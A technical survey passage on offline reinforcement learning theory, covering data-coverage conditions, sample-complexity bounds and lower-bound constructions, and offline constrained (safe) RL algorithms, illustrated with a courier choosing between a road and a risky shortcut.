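If a log records only optimal actions, a learner that copies them can go wrong only in states missing from the log. A state with visit frequency d is missing from a log of N records with probability (1 − d)^N, so it adds d(1 − d)^N to the expected total visit frequency of missing states. This is at most about 1/(2.7N), so S states add at most about S/(2.7N). With 100 states and 10,000 records, that bound is 0.37%, whereas √(S/N) is 10%.

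This faster rate requires C* to stay within about 1/N of 1, so the number of records showing other actions has to stay almost constant as the log grows. When C* is slightly further from 1, the upper bound depends on C* and the lower bound on C* − 1. At C* = 1.01, this difference alone separates the bounds by a factor of about 10. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that VI-LCB achieves the lower rate, and they prove that a similar algorithm does so for one-step problems with at least two states.

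Copying the most common action in each state is not a safe alternative. At C* = 1.2, up to a sixth of the records can show wrong actions. If these are all from the same few states, the wrong action can be the most common one there. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct one-step problems in which, as the log grows, this method's expected loss tends to a limit of at least C* − 1, here 0.2. VI-LCB avoids this because it also uses the rewards.

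### Finding an exactly optimal policy

A small suboptimality gap may not be enough for proofs that assume an exactly optimal policy. In a problem with many states, a policy can have a tiny gap and still choose the wrong action in a state it rarely visits.

Exact optimality depends on how much worse the second-best action is. Let Δ be the smallest positive loss from taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally afterwards. For the courier without a cost limit, Δ is 0.4. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cui and Du, 2022) analyses how a version of VI-LCB performs when Δ is known to be positive. The algorithm doesn't need Δ as an input.

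With a finite C*, they show that about

H⁴ × S × C*/(ε × Δ)

trajectories are enough for a gap of ε. This is an improvement on H³ × S × C*/ε² when ε is smaller than Δ/H. With H = 10, Δ = 0.4 and ε = 0.004, it is ten times less data. But the requirement still goes to infinity as ε goes to zero. Their lower bound explains why: the optimal policy may reach some states with a probability of only about ε, and a log of this length contains too few visits to learn the right action there.

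To remove ε altogether, they assume that the data include every state and action that any optimal policy visits, each with probability at least p at the relevant step. VI-LCB then returns an exactly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ from about

H³ × ln(1/δ)/(p × Δ²)

trajectories, up to other logarithms. The main step of the proof is short. With this much data, the pessimistic estimate for each optimal action a* is less than Δ below its true value Q*. For any suboptimal action a′ in the same state,

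Q̂(a*) > Q*(a*) − Δ ≥ Q*(a′) ≥ Q̂(a′)

so the algorithm picks an optimal action. For the courier, with H = 1, p = 0.01 and Δ = 0.4, the formula gives 1/(0.01 × 0.16) = 625 deliveries before constants and logarithms.

The words "any optimal policy" matter here. Wang and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the data cover one optimal policy but not all of them. Going left leads to a state with a noisy reward that averages 1/2. Going right leads to one of k states at random. Both actions pay exactly 1/2 in each of these states except the last, where action A pays 1/2 − τ and action B pays 1/2. The behaviour policy goes right with probability k/(k + 1) and always takes action A in the second step.

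Going left and then taking A is optimal, and the data cover it. But the reward on the left is noisy and has few records, so its penalty is larger than the loss of τ/k from going right and taking A. VI-LCB therefore tends to go right. The data contain no records of B in the last state, so VI-LCB wrongly takes A there. Wang and colleagues show that with C(k + 1)/τ² trajectories, where C is a constant above 10, VI-LCB returns a suboptimal policy more than half the time.

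With k = 20 and τ = 0.01, the log has more than 2 million trajectories, and the mistake reduces the reward by only 0.0005 out of a total of 0.5. The failure is also specific to logs of about this size. With roughly k² times as much data, the penalty on the left would fall below τ/k, and the algorithm would go left.

Requiring exact optimality is a bigger problem for safety algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier λ. The courier's two routes have equal scores at the optimal multiplier, λ* = 0.4, so Δ shrinks as λ approaches 0.4. At λ = 0.39, the shortcut scores 0.01 more than the road, and the formula gives 1 million deliveries instead of 625. A proof that allows a small ε doesn't need the extra deliveries, because choosing the wrong route at that multiplier lowers the score by only 0.01.

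## Why coverage is not enough in large problems

VI-LCB keeps a separate estimate for every state, so it needs more data as the number of states grows. If a courier's state records whether each of 30 streets is clear or blocked, there are about a billion states. If all are equally likely, a log of 100,000 deliveries contains only about five pairs that started in the same state. Learning from such a log requires generalising from the states in it to other states. Good coverage is then not enough, because the result also depends on the assumptions used to relate them.

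### A class of candidate functions

Theorists usually give the learner a class F of candidate functions, each of which assigns a value to every state and action. F might contain all weighted sums of some features, or all settings of a neural network. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) calls learning sample-efficient if the number of records needed is at most polynomial in 1/ε, the effective horizon, the coverage coefficient and the logarithm of the size of F, with no dependence on the number of states. The logarithm grows slowly, and is only about 14 for a class of a million functions.

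Realizability assumes that the function class F contains Q*, where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose every function in a courier's class values the shortcut at 0.4 more than the road, but the road is worth 0.6 and the shortcut only 0.2, so no function in the class is right. A learner with a log of road trips would value the shortcut at 1, take it, and lose 0.4 per delivery compared with the road, no matter how long the log is.

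Bellman completeness requires F to contain the update Tf for every f in F. Here Tf is the reward plus the discounted value that f assigns to the best action in the next state.

A standard two-state example shows how completeness can fail even when realizability holds. State A always leads to state B, state B leads back to itself, and there are no rewards. The class contains every function that gives A some value θ and B twice that value. The true values are zero, so the class is realizable with θ = 0. But if θ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the Bellman update gives both states the value 1.8. The resulting function is outside the class, because a function in the class can give both states the same value only if that value is zero.

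This matters for fitted Q iteration, which replaces f in each round with the function in F closest to Tf. With equal numbers of records from both stops, each round multiplies θ by 1.08, so an initial estimate of 1 grows to about 2,200 after 100 rounds. This happens despite adequate coverage, since the only policy has a concentrability coefficient of 1.8 if it starts at A.

A different algorithm would solve this example by choosing the function that best matches its own update, which is θ = 0. Foster and colleagues point out that realizability and all-policy coverage are enough when transitions are deterministic. Random transitions make this harder because even the correct function doesn't match individual records. If the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct prediction of ½ (ignoring discounting) has an average squared error of ¼. Without repeated records of the same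 state and action, the learner can't easily distinguish this noise from an error in the function.

Completeness lets the learner separate noise from real error in f. For each f, the learner finds the function in F that best predicts the update targets. Since Tf is in F, the error of this best function is mostly noise, and any additional error of f is a real mistake. With completeness and all-policy coverage, fitted Q iteration is sample-efficient because each round's regression is accurate on the data and C_all limits how much the error can grow under any other policy.

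Che notes that adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness, so a larger class isn't always better. In the two-stop example, the class containing only the zero function is complete, but adding the function with values 1 and 2 breaks completeness because its update, 1.8 at both stops, is not in the class.

### When the data cover too much

In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and all-policy coverage are not enough by themselves. Foster and colleagues proved this with a problem that has only one real decision. At the start, the learner chooses between a fixed reward of 3/8 per step forever and a gamble. The gamble leads to a random member of a hidden subset of intermediate states, and from there to state X, where the reward is 1 per step, or state Y, where it is 0. (These figures leave out discounting.) No policy can reach the other intermediate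 states, which lead to Y or to a further state Z.

The learner has to distinguish two kinds of world:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better first choice | Fixed reward | Gamble |

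Half of the data come from the intermediate states, spread evenly over reachable and unreachable ones. In both worlds, 1/8 of these records lead to X, 1/2 to Y and 3/8 to Z, so counting outcomes can't tell the two worlds apart. The rewards in Z would, but the data contain no records from Z. All-policy coverage doesn't require such records because no policy reaches Z, and C_all is at most 16.

Within each world, all intermediate states have the same value regardless of which ones are reachable, so F needs only two functions, one for each world. These functions also give the value of every policy, because actions make no difference after the start.

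To tell the worlds apart, the learner needs repeated records of the same intermediate states, and these are rare when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that with fewer than about S^(1/3)/20 records, where S is the number of states, any offline learner has an expected loss of at least γ²/(32(1 − γ)) in one of the worlds. With γ = 0.9, that is about 0.25, a quarter of the difference between the two choices. A million records would be too few for a problem with 8 × 10²¹ states, which 73 yes-or-no features are enough to describe. An online learner could gamble 96 times, count how often it reached X, and get the right answer with at least 95% probability.

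The unreachable states cause the difficulty, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the log included only reachable intermediate states, the share leading to X would be 1/4 or 1/2, and the learner could easily tell which. Records of unreachable states could also distort the learner's estimates in Che's cleaning-robot example, but here no algorithm can avoid the damage.

A log from real policies can't contain unreachable states, but a weaker form of over-coverage remains. Foster and colleagues replace Z with a series of similar layers, so that policies reach the informative reward only with exponentially small probability. Learning then takes at least about

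min{S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1 − γ))}

records, where C limits C_all. For C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, the middle term is only 4. At C = 640 it is about a million, so this version is informative only when coverage is fairly poor.

Completeness would rule out the original construction, but it would require a very large function class. Applying World 2's update to World 1's value function gives γ/2 for reachable states and γ/6 for unreachable ones. A complete class therefore needs a separate function for every possible set of reachable states. With 100 intermediate states, of which 25 are reachable, there are about 2 × 10²³ such sets. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to the number of states, S, so the usual guarantee would again require an amount of data that grows with S.

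Stronger coverage can also remove the difficulty. Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability is enough under pushforward concentrability, the condition on individual transitions. The construction violates this condition because recorded transitions lead to Z, but the data contain no records from Z.

### Adding a class of density ratios

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) avoids completeness by giving the learner a second class of functions, which are candidates for the density ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a) that defines concentrability. Its algorithm, PRO-RL, uses the linear program over occupancy measures, with a multiplier for each state to make the visits consistent with the transitions. At the optimum, these multipliers are the state values. PRO-RL searches both classes together, then reweights the behaviour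 policy's actions by the density ratio it finds.

PRO-RL also subtracts a penalty for departing from the data. Without it, the algorithm can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a courier can turn left, where every delivery earns 1, or right, to a junction where one exit earns 1 and the other earns 0. The log includes right turns but no record of either exit. Both turns have an optimal value of 1, so the unpenalised algorithm rates them equally. If it turns right, it picks an exit at random and earns 0.5 less on average. With the penalty, the left turn is rated higher because the data cover everything that follows it.

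Mao (2023) explains the general problem in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions*. The data may cover one optimal policy while the learner returns a different policy that only appears optimal. Mao's remedy is an additional distribution that covers all near-optimal policies, including those whose rule for choosing actions changes over time.

Zhan and colleagues assume single-policy coverage and two forms of realizability. One function class must contain the value function of the penalised problem's solution, and the other must contain its density ratio. The data required grows as 1/ε⁴ when the comparator is the best policy under the penalty, and as 1/ε⁶ when it is the true optimum. Halving ε takes 16 or 64 times as much data, compared with four times in the tabular case. The basic result against the true optimum requires the data to cover both the optimal policy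 and the best policy under the penalty, but a version with an explicit cap on the density ratio removes this requirement.

This is consistent with the result of Foster and colleagues. In their construction, the density ratio is zero for unreachable states and positive for reachable ones, so the second class would need a function for every possible set of reachable states. Assuming a small class of density ratios means assuming that the user already knows a lot about which states good policies visit.

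### Linear environments and whole trajectories

A linear MDP is an environment in which the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear in known features. The update of any function is then linear too, so completeness holds. Che lists this as a case where single-policy coverage is enough, given data from a behaviour policy. But assuming that the environment has this structure is much stronger than assuming that value functions are linear.

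Whole trajectories can sometimes replace this assumption. In the construction with X, Y and Z, a learner with trajectories could look at where each gamble led two steps later. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, prove a general result for problems in which every policy's value function is linear in d known features. With all-policy coverage, about

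C_all⁴ × H⁷ × d⁴/ε²

trajectories are enough, up to constants and logarithms.

Tkachuk and colleagues' method skips states where the choice of action hardly affects the value. Without these states, an environment with linear values for every policy behaves like a linear MDP. To skip a state, the learner has to add up the rewards until the next state where the choice matters, which requires trajectories rather than separate transitions. The amount of data may still be impractical. With C_all, H and d all equal to 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 10¹⁵ trajectories. They also leave open whether a computer could run the method efficiently.

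Trajectories don't help if the learner can represent only one policy's values. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) study how to evaluate a fixed policy whose value function belongs to F. They construct problems in which the policy's concentrability coefficient is of order H³, but the number of trajectories needed for evaluation grows exponentially with H.

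Coverage is not enough because the learner has to treat some states as the same. If every function in F gives two states equal values, and neither state appears twice in the log, the learner cannot tell them apart. Jia and colleagues merge such states, average their transitions according to the data, and calculate concentrability in the merged model. This coefficient determines how hard evaluation is. In the example with X, Y and Z, the merged intermediate states lead to Z with probability 3/8, but the data contain nothing from Z. The merged coefficient is therefore infinite, although the ordinary one is at most 16.

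### Four candidate functions and no safe choice

These results left open whether completeness is enough when the data cover only an optimal policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that it isn't. Their construction satisfies realizability and completeness, with four candidate functions and C* at most 2.

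The learner acts three times in an episode. It first chooses u or v. One choice gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and leads to a random state in group A. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. The learner then has only one available action, which gives no reward and leads from any state in group A to a final state A, and from any state in group B to a final state B.

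In either final state, the learner chooses x, y or z. One of x and y is a trap that costs 2. The other pays 1 in final state A and nothing in final state B. Action z pays nothing in A and 1 in B. There are four families of environments:

| Family | Leads to group A | Leads to group B | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | v | y |
| 2 | u | v | x |
| 3 | v | u | y |
| 4 | v | u | x |

Each family includes every way of dividing the middle states into two equal groups. The optimal policy always goes to group B and then chooses z, earning 3/2 + Δ. Going to group A and avoiding the trap is almost as good, at 3/2.

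The behaviour policy chooses u or v with equal probability and always ends with z. It therefore takes every action of the optimal policy, and half of its visits at each step are to the states that the optimal policy uses, so C* = 2. But a learner cannot tell from the log which of x and y is the trap, so if it goes to group A it should choose z, for a total of only ½.

Four functions are enough because every middle state has an optimal value of 1. The first choice has two possible sets of values, depending on whether u or v has the higher reward, and the final choice has two, depending on the trap. Completeness also holds. In all four functions, the best final action is worth 1 in both A and B, so the update gives every middle state a value of 1. The next update adds 1 to the rewards of u and v, which again gives one of the two possible sets.

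The learner must find out which first choice leads to group B. It can compare the rewards of u and v, but detecting a difference of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. It can also look for a middle state that appears both after a first choice and before a final state. With separate transitions, such matches are unlikely until the log has about √S records. The candidate functions don't help because they give all middle states the same value.

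For example, suppose each group has 10¹² states, Δ is 0.00001, and the log has 10,000 records of each step. Then the expected number of matches is 0.00005. The proof shows that any learner loses at least 0.497 on average over the four families. A learner that tosses a coin to pick u or v, then chooses z, loses about 0.5.

In general, to achieve an expected gap of at most ε, a learner needs at least about

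(1/ε) × min{√S, 1/Δ²}

records, up to a constant. The factor 1/ε comes from adding an earlier step that leads to this problem with probability 4ε and otherwise to a sequence of states with no rewards.

A learner that confuses two actions whose optimal values differ by Δ usually loses only about Δ. Here it loses about 1, because the optimal value of group A depends on an action that the learner can't identify. In a small problem, VI-LCB's pessimism would make the learner avoid group A, but here the learner can't tell which states belong to that group.

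Whole trajectories would reveal where u and v lead, so Liu and colleagues add more middle layers, using an idea from Jia and colleagues. In each new layer, one action stays in the same group, and the other costs 2 and moves to a random state in either group. The behaviour policy chooses between them with equal probability. With 20 such layers, only about one trajectory in a million never reshuffles and so preserves the connection between the first choice and the final state. C* is still at most 4, but the number of trajectories needed is at least about

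(1/ε) × min{2^H, √S, 1/Δ²}

divided by a polynomial in H.

The result depends on F being a class of separate functions. The average of the two final-step functions gives x and y a value of −½ in final state A and −1 in final state B. The best action is then worth 0 in A and 1 in B, so the update gives different values to the two groups. A linear class contains all such averages, so to be complete it would have to distinguish the groups. This fits a positive result Che lists, that single-policy coverage is enough for linear classes with completeness and linear, deterministic rewards.

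Requiring F to contain every policy's value function would also rule out the construction, because the policy "always choose z" is worth 0 from group A and 1 from group B. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 result that single-policy coverage is enough if F meets this requirement and is also complete under every policy's updates.

### Knowing the values and choosing a policy

In the four families, even the wrong candidates have a Bellman error of at most Δ along the optimal policy's path. The learner nearly knows the relevant values before it looks at the data, but it still can't choose a good policy. Liu and colleagues therefore divide offline learning into estimating values and making a decision that is safe for all the values that remain possible. Their bound is

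expected gap ≤ D(η) + η × E

Here E is the estimation error, the largest squared average Bellman error of any remaining candidate under the true optimal policy. D(η) is the decision complexity, and η is a positive number that sets the balance between the two. For each environment that matches a remaining candidate, the calculation of D(η) subtracts η times that environment's own estimation error from the policy's loss. The learner chooses the policy, possibly randomised, that makes the largest result as small as possible, and D(η) is that value.

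Each environment's estimation error is an average under its own optimal policy. Environments whose optimal policies differ greatly from the remaining candidates therefore receive less weight. An online learner could instead test an environment by running its own policy and collecting more data.

The decision rule matters, as a courier's choice between two routes shows. Suppose two candidates remain. Under the first, the road is worth 1 and the shortcut 0. Under the second, the road is worth 0.49 and the shortcut 0.51. A common form of pessimism is to pick the candidate with the lower optimal value, here the second, and follow its best action. The courier then takes the shortcut, which loses 1 if the first candidate is right. Picking the action with the best worst case instead leads to the road, which loses at most 0.02.

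Sometimes the best decision isn't optimal under any candidate. Suppose one route is worth 1 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, another is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second, and a third is worth 0.99 under both. The third route loses only 0.01 whichever candidate is correct, but a rule that first chooses a candidate and then follows its optimal policy would never take it.

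### Conditions that make the decision easier

Liu and colleagues give three conditions that limit the decision complexity. The simplest is a value gap, meaning that the best action in every state is better than the second best by at least Δ. They prove that

D(η) ≤ H²/(2ηΔ²) + ηE

With the best choice of η, the expected gap is then at most 2H√E/Δ. Under completeness, E shrinks in proportion to C*/n, so the amount of data needed grows like C*/(Δ²ε²). Reducing Δ by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as much data. The four families show that some dependence on 1/Δ² is unavoidable when there are many states.

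This condition is a poor fit for safety algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, because the courier's value gap disappears at λ*. A tie is harmless in a single delivery, but in a longer task, one of the tied actions might lead to states where the data contain no examples of how to continue.

Regularisation is an alternative that doesn't require a value gap. It subtracts from the objective a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which makes the best policy unique and keeps it from shifting abruptly when the estimated values change slightly. The data requirement then grows like C*/ε², where ε is the gap in the penalised objective. But the constants can be large. With a standard penalty of weight 1 and H = 10, the bound on the gap is about 123,000 × √E. Liu and colleagues also use this setting to give the first sample-size guarantee outside the tabular case for Conservative Q-Learning,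 a widely used offline algorithm.

A curved decision boundary is useful for continuous actions, where there is always another action almost as good as the best. The condition requires an action's loss to be at least κ × distance^β, where distance is between the action's features and those of the best action. For example, suppose the action is a direction on a circle and its value is the cosine of its angle from the best direction. The loss is half the squared distance, so κ = ½ and β = 2. Balancing the terms in the theorem gives a data requirement of about 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² when β = 1.

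Each of these conditions also needs a way to control the estimation error, such as completeness, a realizable class of density ratios, or low Bellman rank. Low Bellman rank means that the average Bellman errors of all policies and functions depend on only a few numbers. This last option requires an unusual dataset, in which each entry contains two independent transitions from the same randomly chosen policy, and those policies must cover the optimal policy's features.

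Even with a value gap, the learner may do much worse than some policy the data cover, whereas VI-LCB avoids this in small problems. Liu and colleagues change the four families so that u always gives 0.1 more reward than v. The learner can easily detect this difference but can no longer use it to tell which choice leads to group B. The data still cover the policy that goes to B and chooses z, but the learner can't find that policy without a very large log.

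### Which assumptions are enough

The table lists the main combinations. "Yes" means that a reasonable amount of data is enough regardless of the number of states, and "no" means that some problems satisfying the assumptions require far more. The task is to find a near-optimal policy, except where the table mentions evaluation.

| Data cover | F contains | Other assumptions | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
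| All transitions (pushforward) | Q* | None | Yes |
| All policies | Every policy's values | None | No |
| All policies | Every policy's values | Linear values, whole trajectories | Yes |
| All policies | Q* | Completeness | Yes |
| Policy to evaluate | That policy's values | Whole trajectories | No, for evaluation |
| An optimal policy | Q* | Linear MDP, data from a behaviour policy | Yes |
| An optimal policy | Q* | Linear class, completeness, linear deterministic rewards | Yes |
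| An optimal policy | Every policy's values | Completeness for every policy's updates | Yes |
| An optimal policy | Values for the penalised problem | Realizable density ratios | Yes |
| An optimal policy | Q* | Completeness | No |
| An optimal policy | Q* | Completeness and a value gap or curved boundary | Yes |
| Optimal policy of the penalised problem | Its optimal values | Completeness and regularisation | Yes, for the penalised objective |

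## Which policies the data must cover when there is a safety limit

O3SRL calls its offline RL oracle at many values of the multiplier λ, and each value can make a different policy optimal. Chemingui and colleagues assume that the oracle's error shrinks at the same rate for every λ, arguing that most measures of coverage depend very little on the reward function. All-policy concentrability fits that description, but C*, the single-policy coefficient used in most recent guarantees, does depend on the reward function.

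### How coverage changes with the multiplier

The concentrability coefficient of a named policy doesn't involve the reward, and neither does C_all, the coefficient of the worst-covered policy. But C* belongs to the optimal policy, and the reward determines which policy that is. For the cautious courier's log:

| Multiplier | Optimal policy | C* |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Always the shortcut | 100 |
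| Exactly 0.4 | Any policy | 1 |
| Above 0.4 | Always the road | 1.01 |

The tabular data requirement is proportional to C*, so it is about 100 times larger just below 0.4 than just above it. At exactly 0.4, every policy has the same score, so the courier's own behaviour is optimal and the log covers it perfectly.

Chemingui and colleagues allow for a constant factor between multipliers, but the factor can be infinite. Suppose there is a third route along a railway line, which the courier has never taken, with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 3. This route has the highest score when λ is below 0.1, so C* is infinite for those values of λ and no oracle can guarantee a near-optimal policy. Yet the best permitted policy is still the quarter mixture, with a coefficient of 25. The bandit version of O3SRL always includes λ = 0 among its multipliers, so its oracle has to find the policy with the highest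 reward, ignoring cost.

A finite C_all would solve the problem, because C* can't exceed it at any λ. But Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe and Efficient* that covering every policy means visiting every dangerous state and action, which is impractical in safe RL.

### Competing only with the best permitted policy

O3SRL's safety guarantee can be proved with much less coverage. Let π* be the best permitted policy, and suppose the oracle guarantees only that its policy πₜ scores at most ε below π* at each multiplier λₜ:

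L(πₜ, λₜ) ≥ L(π*, λₜ) − ε

Because π* meets the cost limit, its score is at least its reward V(π*) at every multiplier. Let π̄ be the final mixture, R the regret over T rounds and B the cap on the multiplier. Averaging over the rounds and applying the no-regret rule gives, for every λ between 0 and B,

V(π*) − ε ≤ average of L(πₜ, λₜ) ≤ L(π̄, λ) + R/T

As in the earlier proof, setting λ = 0 bounds the loss of reward, here by ε + R/T, and setting λ = B bounds v, the amount by which the mixture exceeds the cost limit. For B greater than the optimal multiplier λ*,

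v ≤ (ε + R/T)/(B − λ*)

Both bounds are half as large as those derived from the equilibrium. With a total error of 0.02 and a cap of 5, the courier's mixture loses at most 0.02 of reward and exceeds the limit by at most about 0.004.

The oracle now has to compete with only one policy, whose coefficient is 25 at every multiplier, so the missing railway trips no longer matter. In small problems, VI-LCB can provide this guarantee because its error bound holds for any comparator policy that the data cover.

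The best permitted policy may have to randomise, which slightly increases the number of state–action pairs the data must cover. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) shows that with S states and I limits, some optimal policy uses at most S + I pairs. A single cost limit therefore adds at most one pair to the S that a deterministic policy uses.

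If the log doesn't cover π*, the same argument works for any other permitted policy π_c, but the bound on the excess cost becomes

(V(π*) − V(π_c) + ε + R/T)/(B − λ*)

If the log contains only road trips, π_c is "always the road", which earns 0.1 less than π*, and the bound rises from 0.004 to 0.12/4.6, or about 0.026. Poor coverage can therefore weaken the safety guarantee as well as lower the reward.

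O3SRL must still estimate the cost of each intermediate policy to update λ. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) notes that the data may not cover those policies. Evaluating them accurately would bring back the strong coverage requirement.

In small problems, pessimism can solve this too. Suppose the learner chooses policies and updates λ using estimates that, with high probability, never overstate any policy's reward or understate its cost. If the estimates for π* are off by at most e_r for reward and e_c for cost, the chosen policy's estimated score is at least V(π*) − e_r − B × e_c. The mixture's true score is at least its estimated score, so the earlier bounds hold with ε = e_r + B × e_c. These bounds hold even if the estimates for other policies are far too pessimistic.

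### Methods built for partial coverage

The learner can also solve the CMDP as a linear program over occupancy measures, which avoids evaluating a series of intermediate policies. It estimates the reward and cost of a candidate occupancy measure d by weighting each record by the density ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a).

Chen, Zhang and Wen's algorithm, DPDL, considers only occupancy measures whose density ratios are at most a chosen number ψ. This prevents a few rare records from dominating the estimates. The user has to choose ψ at least as large as C*, which here means the coefficient of the best permitted policy. Some policy within the same ratio limit must also satisfy every cost limit with room to spare, an assumption called Slater's condition. If the spare cost is φ per step, the algorithm needs about

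(S + I) × C*/(φ² × (1 − γ)⁴ × ε²)

records, leaving out constants and logarithms. With high probability, the policy it returns is then within a constant multiple of ε of the best and violates none of the limits. Their lower bound has (1 − γ)³ and no φ but is otherwise the same. (If S + I is larger than the number of state–action pairs, that number replaces it in both bounds.)

The factor φ² comes from requiring strict safety. DPDL uses slightly tighter limits than the real ones to allow for errors in its estimates. Tightening a limit by x reduces the reward by about λ*x, and λ* can be large when the limits leave little slack. The learner then needs more accurate cost estimates to keep the loss of reward small.

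*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds a similar difference for online learners. A constrained problem takes no more data than an unconstrained one if small violations are acceptable, but otherwise the data needed grows with the inverse square of the spare cost. Chen, Zhang and Wen also prove that without Slater's condition, no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation. For any dataset size n, there is a problem in which the expected violation is at least of order √(S × C/((1 − γ)³n)) or 1/(1 − γ), whichever is smaller, where C is the allowed concentrability.

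Choosing ψ too low is also a safety problem. With ψ = 10, the courier can take the shortcut on at most 10% of deliveries. This earns 0.64, which is 0.06 less than the best permitted policy earns. DPDL's guarantee then allows the learned policy to violate the safety limit by up to 0.06.

When C* is unknown, Chen, Zhang and Wen suggest doubling ψ until the reward stops rising. For the courier, and ignoring estimation error, the results are:

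| ψ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward | 0.604 | 0.608 | 0.616 | 0.632 | 0.664 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The procedure should stop after ψ = 64. But if it ignores gains below 0.005, it stops at ψ = 2, where the reward is 0.092 below the best. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound on the gap includes a factor of C*/ψ. The theorem guarantees that the final ψ is at least C* only if ε is below a threshold that depends on the unknown problem.

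DPDL also works on a single long trajectory, but the amount of data it needs grows with the square of the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting later states. A mixing time of ten steps requires about 100 times as many records as a mixing time of one step.

Zhang and colleagues' method, POCC, handles large problems by choosing the density ratio from a class of functions, which must contain the ratio for the best permitted policy. A second class must be rich enough to test whether the visits implied by each candidate ratio are consistent with the transitions. POCC also requires the behaviour policy, because it multiplies that policy's action probabilities by the learned ratio to get the new policy. A company may know the behaviour policy if its own software generated the log, but a hospital is unlikely to know the policy its physicians followed.

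Zhang and colleagues report an error of order 1/((1 − γ)√n) and call this an improvement on DPDL's 1/((1 − γ)²√n). However, they measure reward per step, while Chen, Zhang and Wen measure the discounted total. On the same scale, both errors grow with the horizon at the same rate.

Ko and colleagues' algorithm, PDOCRL, doesn't require the behaviour policy, because it optimises the new policy as a separate variable. In their experiments on eight simulated robot tasks, PDOCRL's average cost was 0.30 times the limit. A version that calculated the policy from the density ratio averaged 1.96 times the limit and earned less reward.

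In exchange, PDOCRL needs a function class that contains the value function of every candidate policy, for the reward and for certain combinations of reward and cost. Ko and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is not always enough. The optimisation can have an equilibrium at a policy that isn't optimal, even if the classes contain the best permitted policy, its occupancy measure and the optimal values at every multiplier.

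The table compares the three methods. Errors are per step and leave out logarithms and the complexity of the function classes. The errors for PDOCRL also leave out factors for the horizon and the spare cost.

| | DPDL | POCC | PDOCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem size | Small | Large | Large |
| Error after n records | √((S + I) × C*/n)/(φ(1 − γ)) | C*/((1 − γ)√n) | C*/√n |
| Cost limit | Met with high probability | Small excess possible | Small excess possible |
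| User must know | Bound on C*, spare cost | Bound on density ratios, behaviour policy | Bound on C*, spare cost |
| Main function-class assumptions | None | Best policy's density ratio, consistency checks | Best policy's density ratio, every policy's values |

For a fixed error, the amount of data DPDL needs grows in proportion to C*, while the amount POCC and PDOCRL need grows with the square of C*. Doubling C* therefore doubles the data needed for DPDL and quadruples it for POCC and PDOCRL.

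PDOCRL's guarantee under a safety limit applies only if the data cover the best policy that meets the limit. If there is no limit, a version of the algorithm is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy the data cover.

### Careful operators and missing records of harm

Even this weaker coverage requirement is hard to meet with a log from a careful operator. Let c̄ be the average cost per record in the data distribution. The best permitted policy visits each state and action at most C* times as often as the data do, so its average cost per step is at most C* × c̄. If it uses up the whole cost limit κ, then

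C* ≥ (1 − γ)κ/c̄

For the courier, this is 0.25/0.01 = 25, which equals the coefficient of the quarter mixture. If an operator's average cost is a thousandth of the limit, C* is at least 1,000. Steier gives hospital records and logs of human driving as typical offline data, and the people who produced both were trying to avoid harm.

A low C* doesn't guarantee good cost estimates either, because a log can include the shortcut but none of its rare harm. If the shortcut costs 100 on one trip in 100 and nothing on the others, its average cost and all the coefficients stay the same, but a log of 10,000 deliveries by the cautious courier has a 37% chance of containing no harmful trip.

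The shortcut's cost has a standard deviation of about 10, so estimating its average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 shortcut trips, or a million deliveries. If the shortcut cost exactly 1 every time, a single trip would be enough. Theorems that assume costs between 0 and 1 can still apply if every cost is divided by 100, but this also reduces the limit to 0.0025, so the estimates have to be 100 times as precise.

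### Staying within safe data

A learner can sometimes be safe without any records of harm. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained standard offline algorithms on datasets whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The algorithms often did surprisingly well. In one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, the behaviour policy scored 44 on average. A pessimistic algorithm called ATAC scored 85 with the true rewards and between 91 and 94 with the wrong ones.

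Their explanation is that a pessimistic algorithm has an incentive to stay within the data for the whole task, whatever the rewards are, which they call the survival instinct. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well even if rewards outside the data are very low. This has the same effect as adding a cost for every state and action outside the data and setting the cost limit to zero. The algorithm therefore behaves as if it were solving a CMDP, even though it is given no costs.

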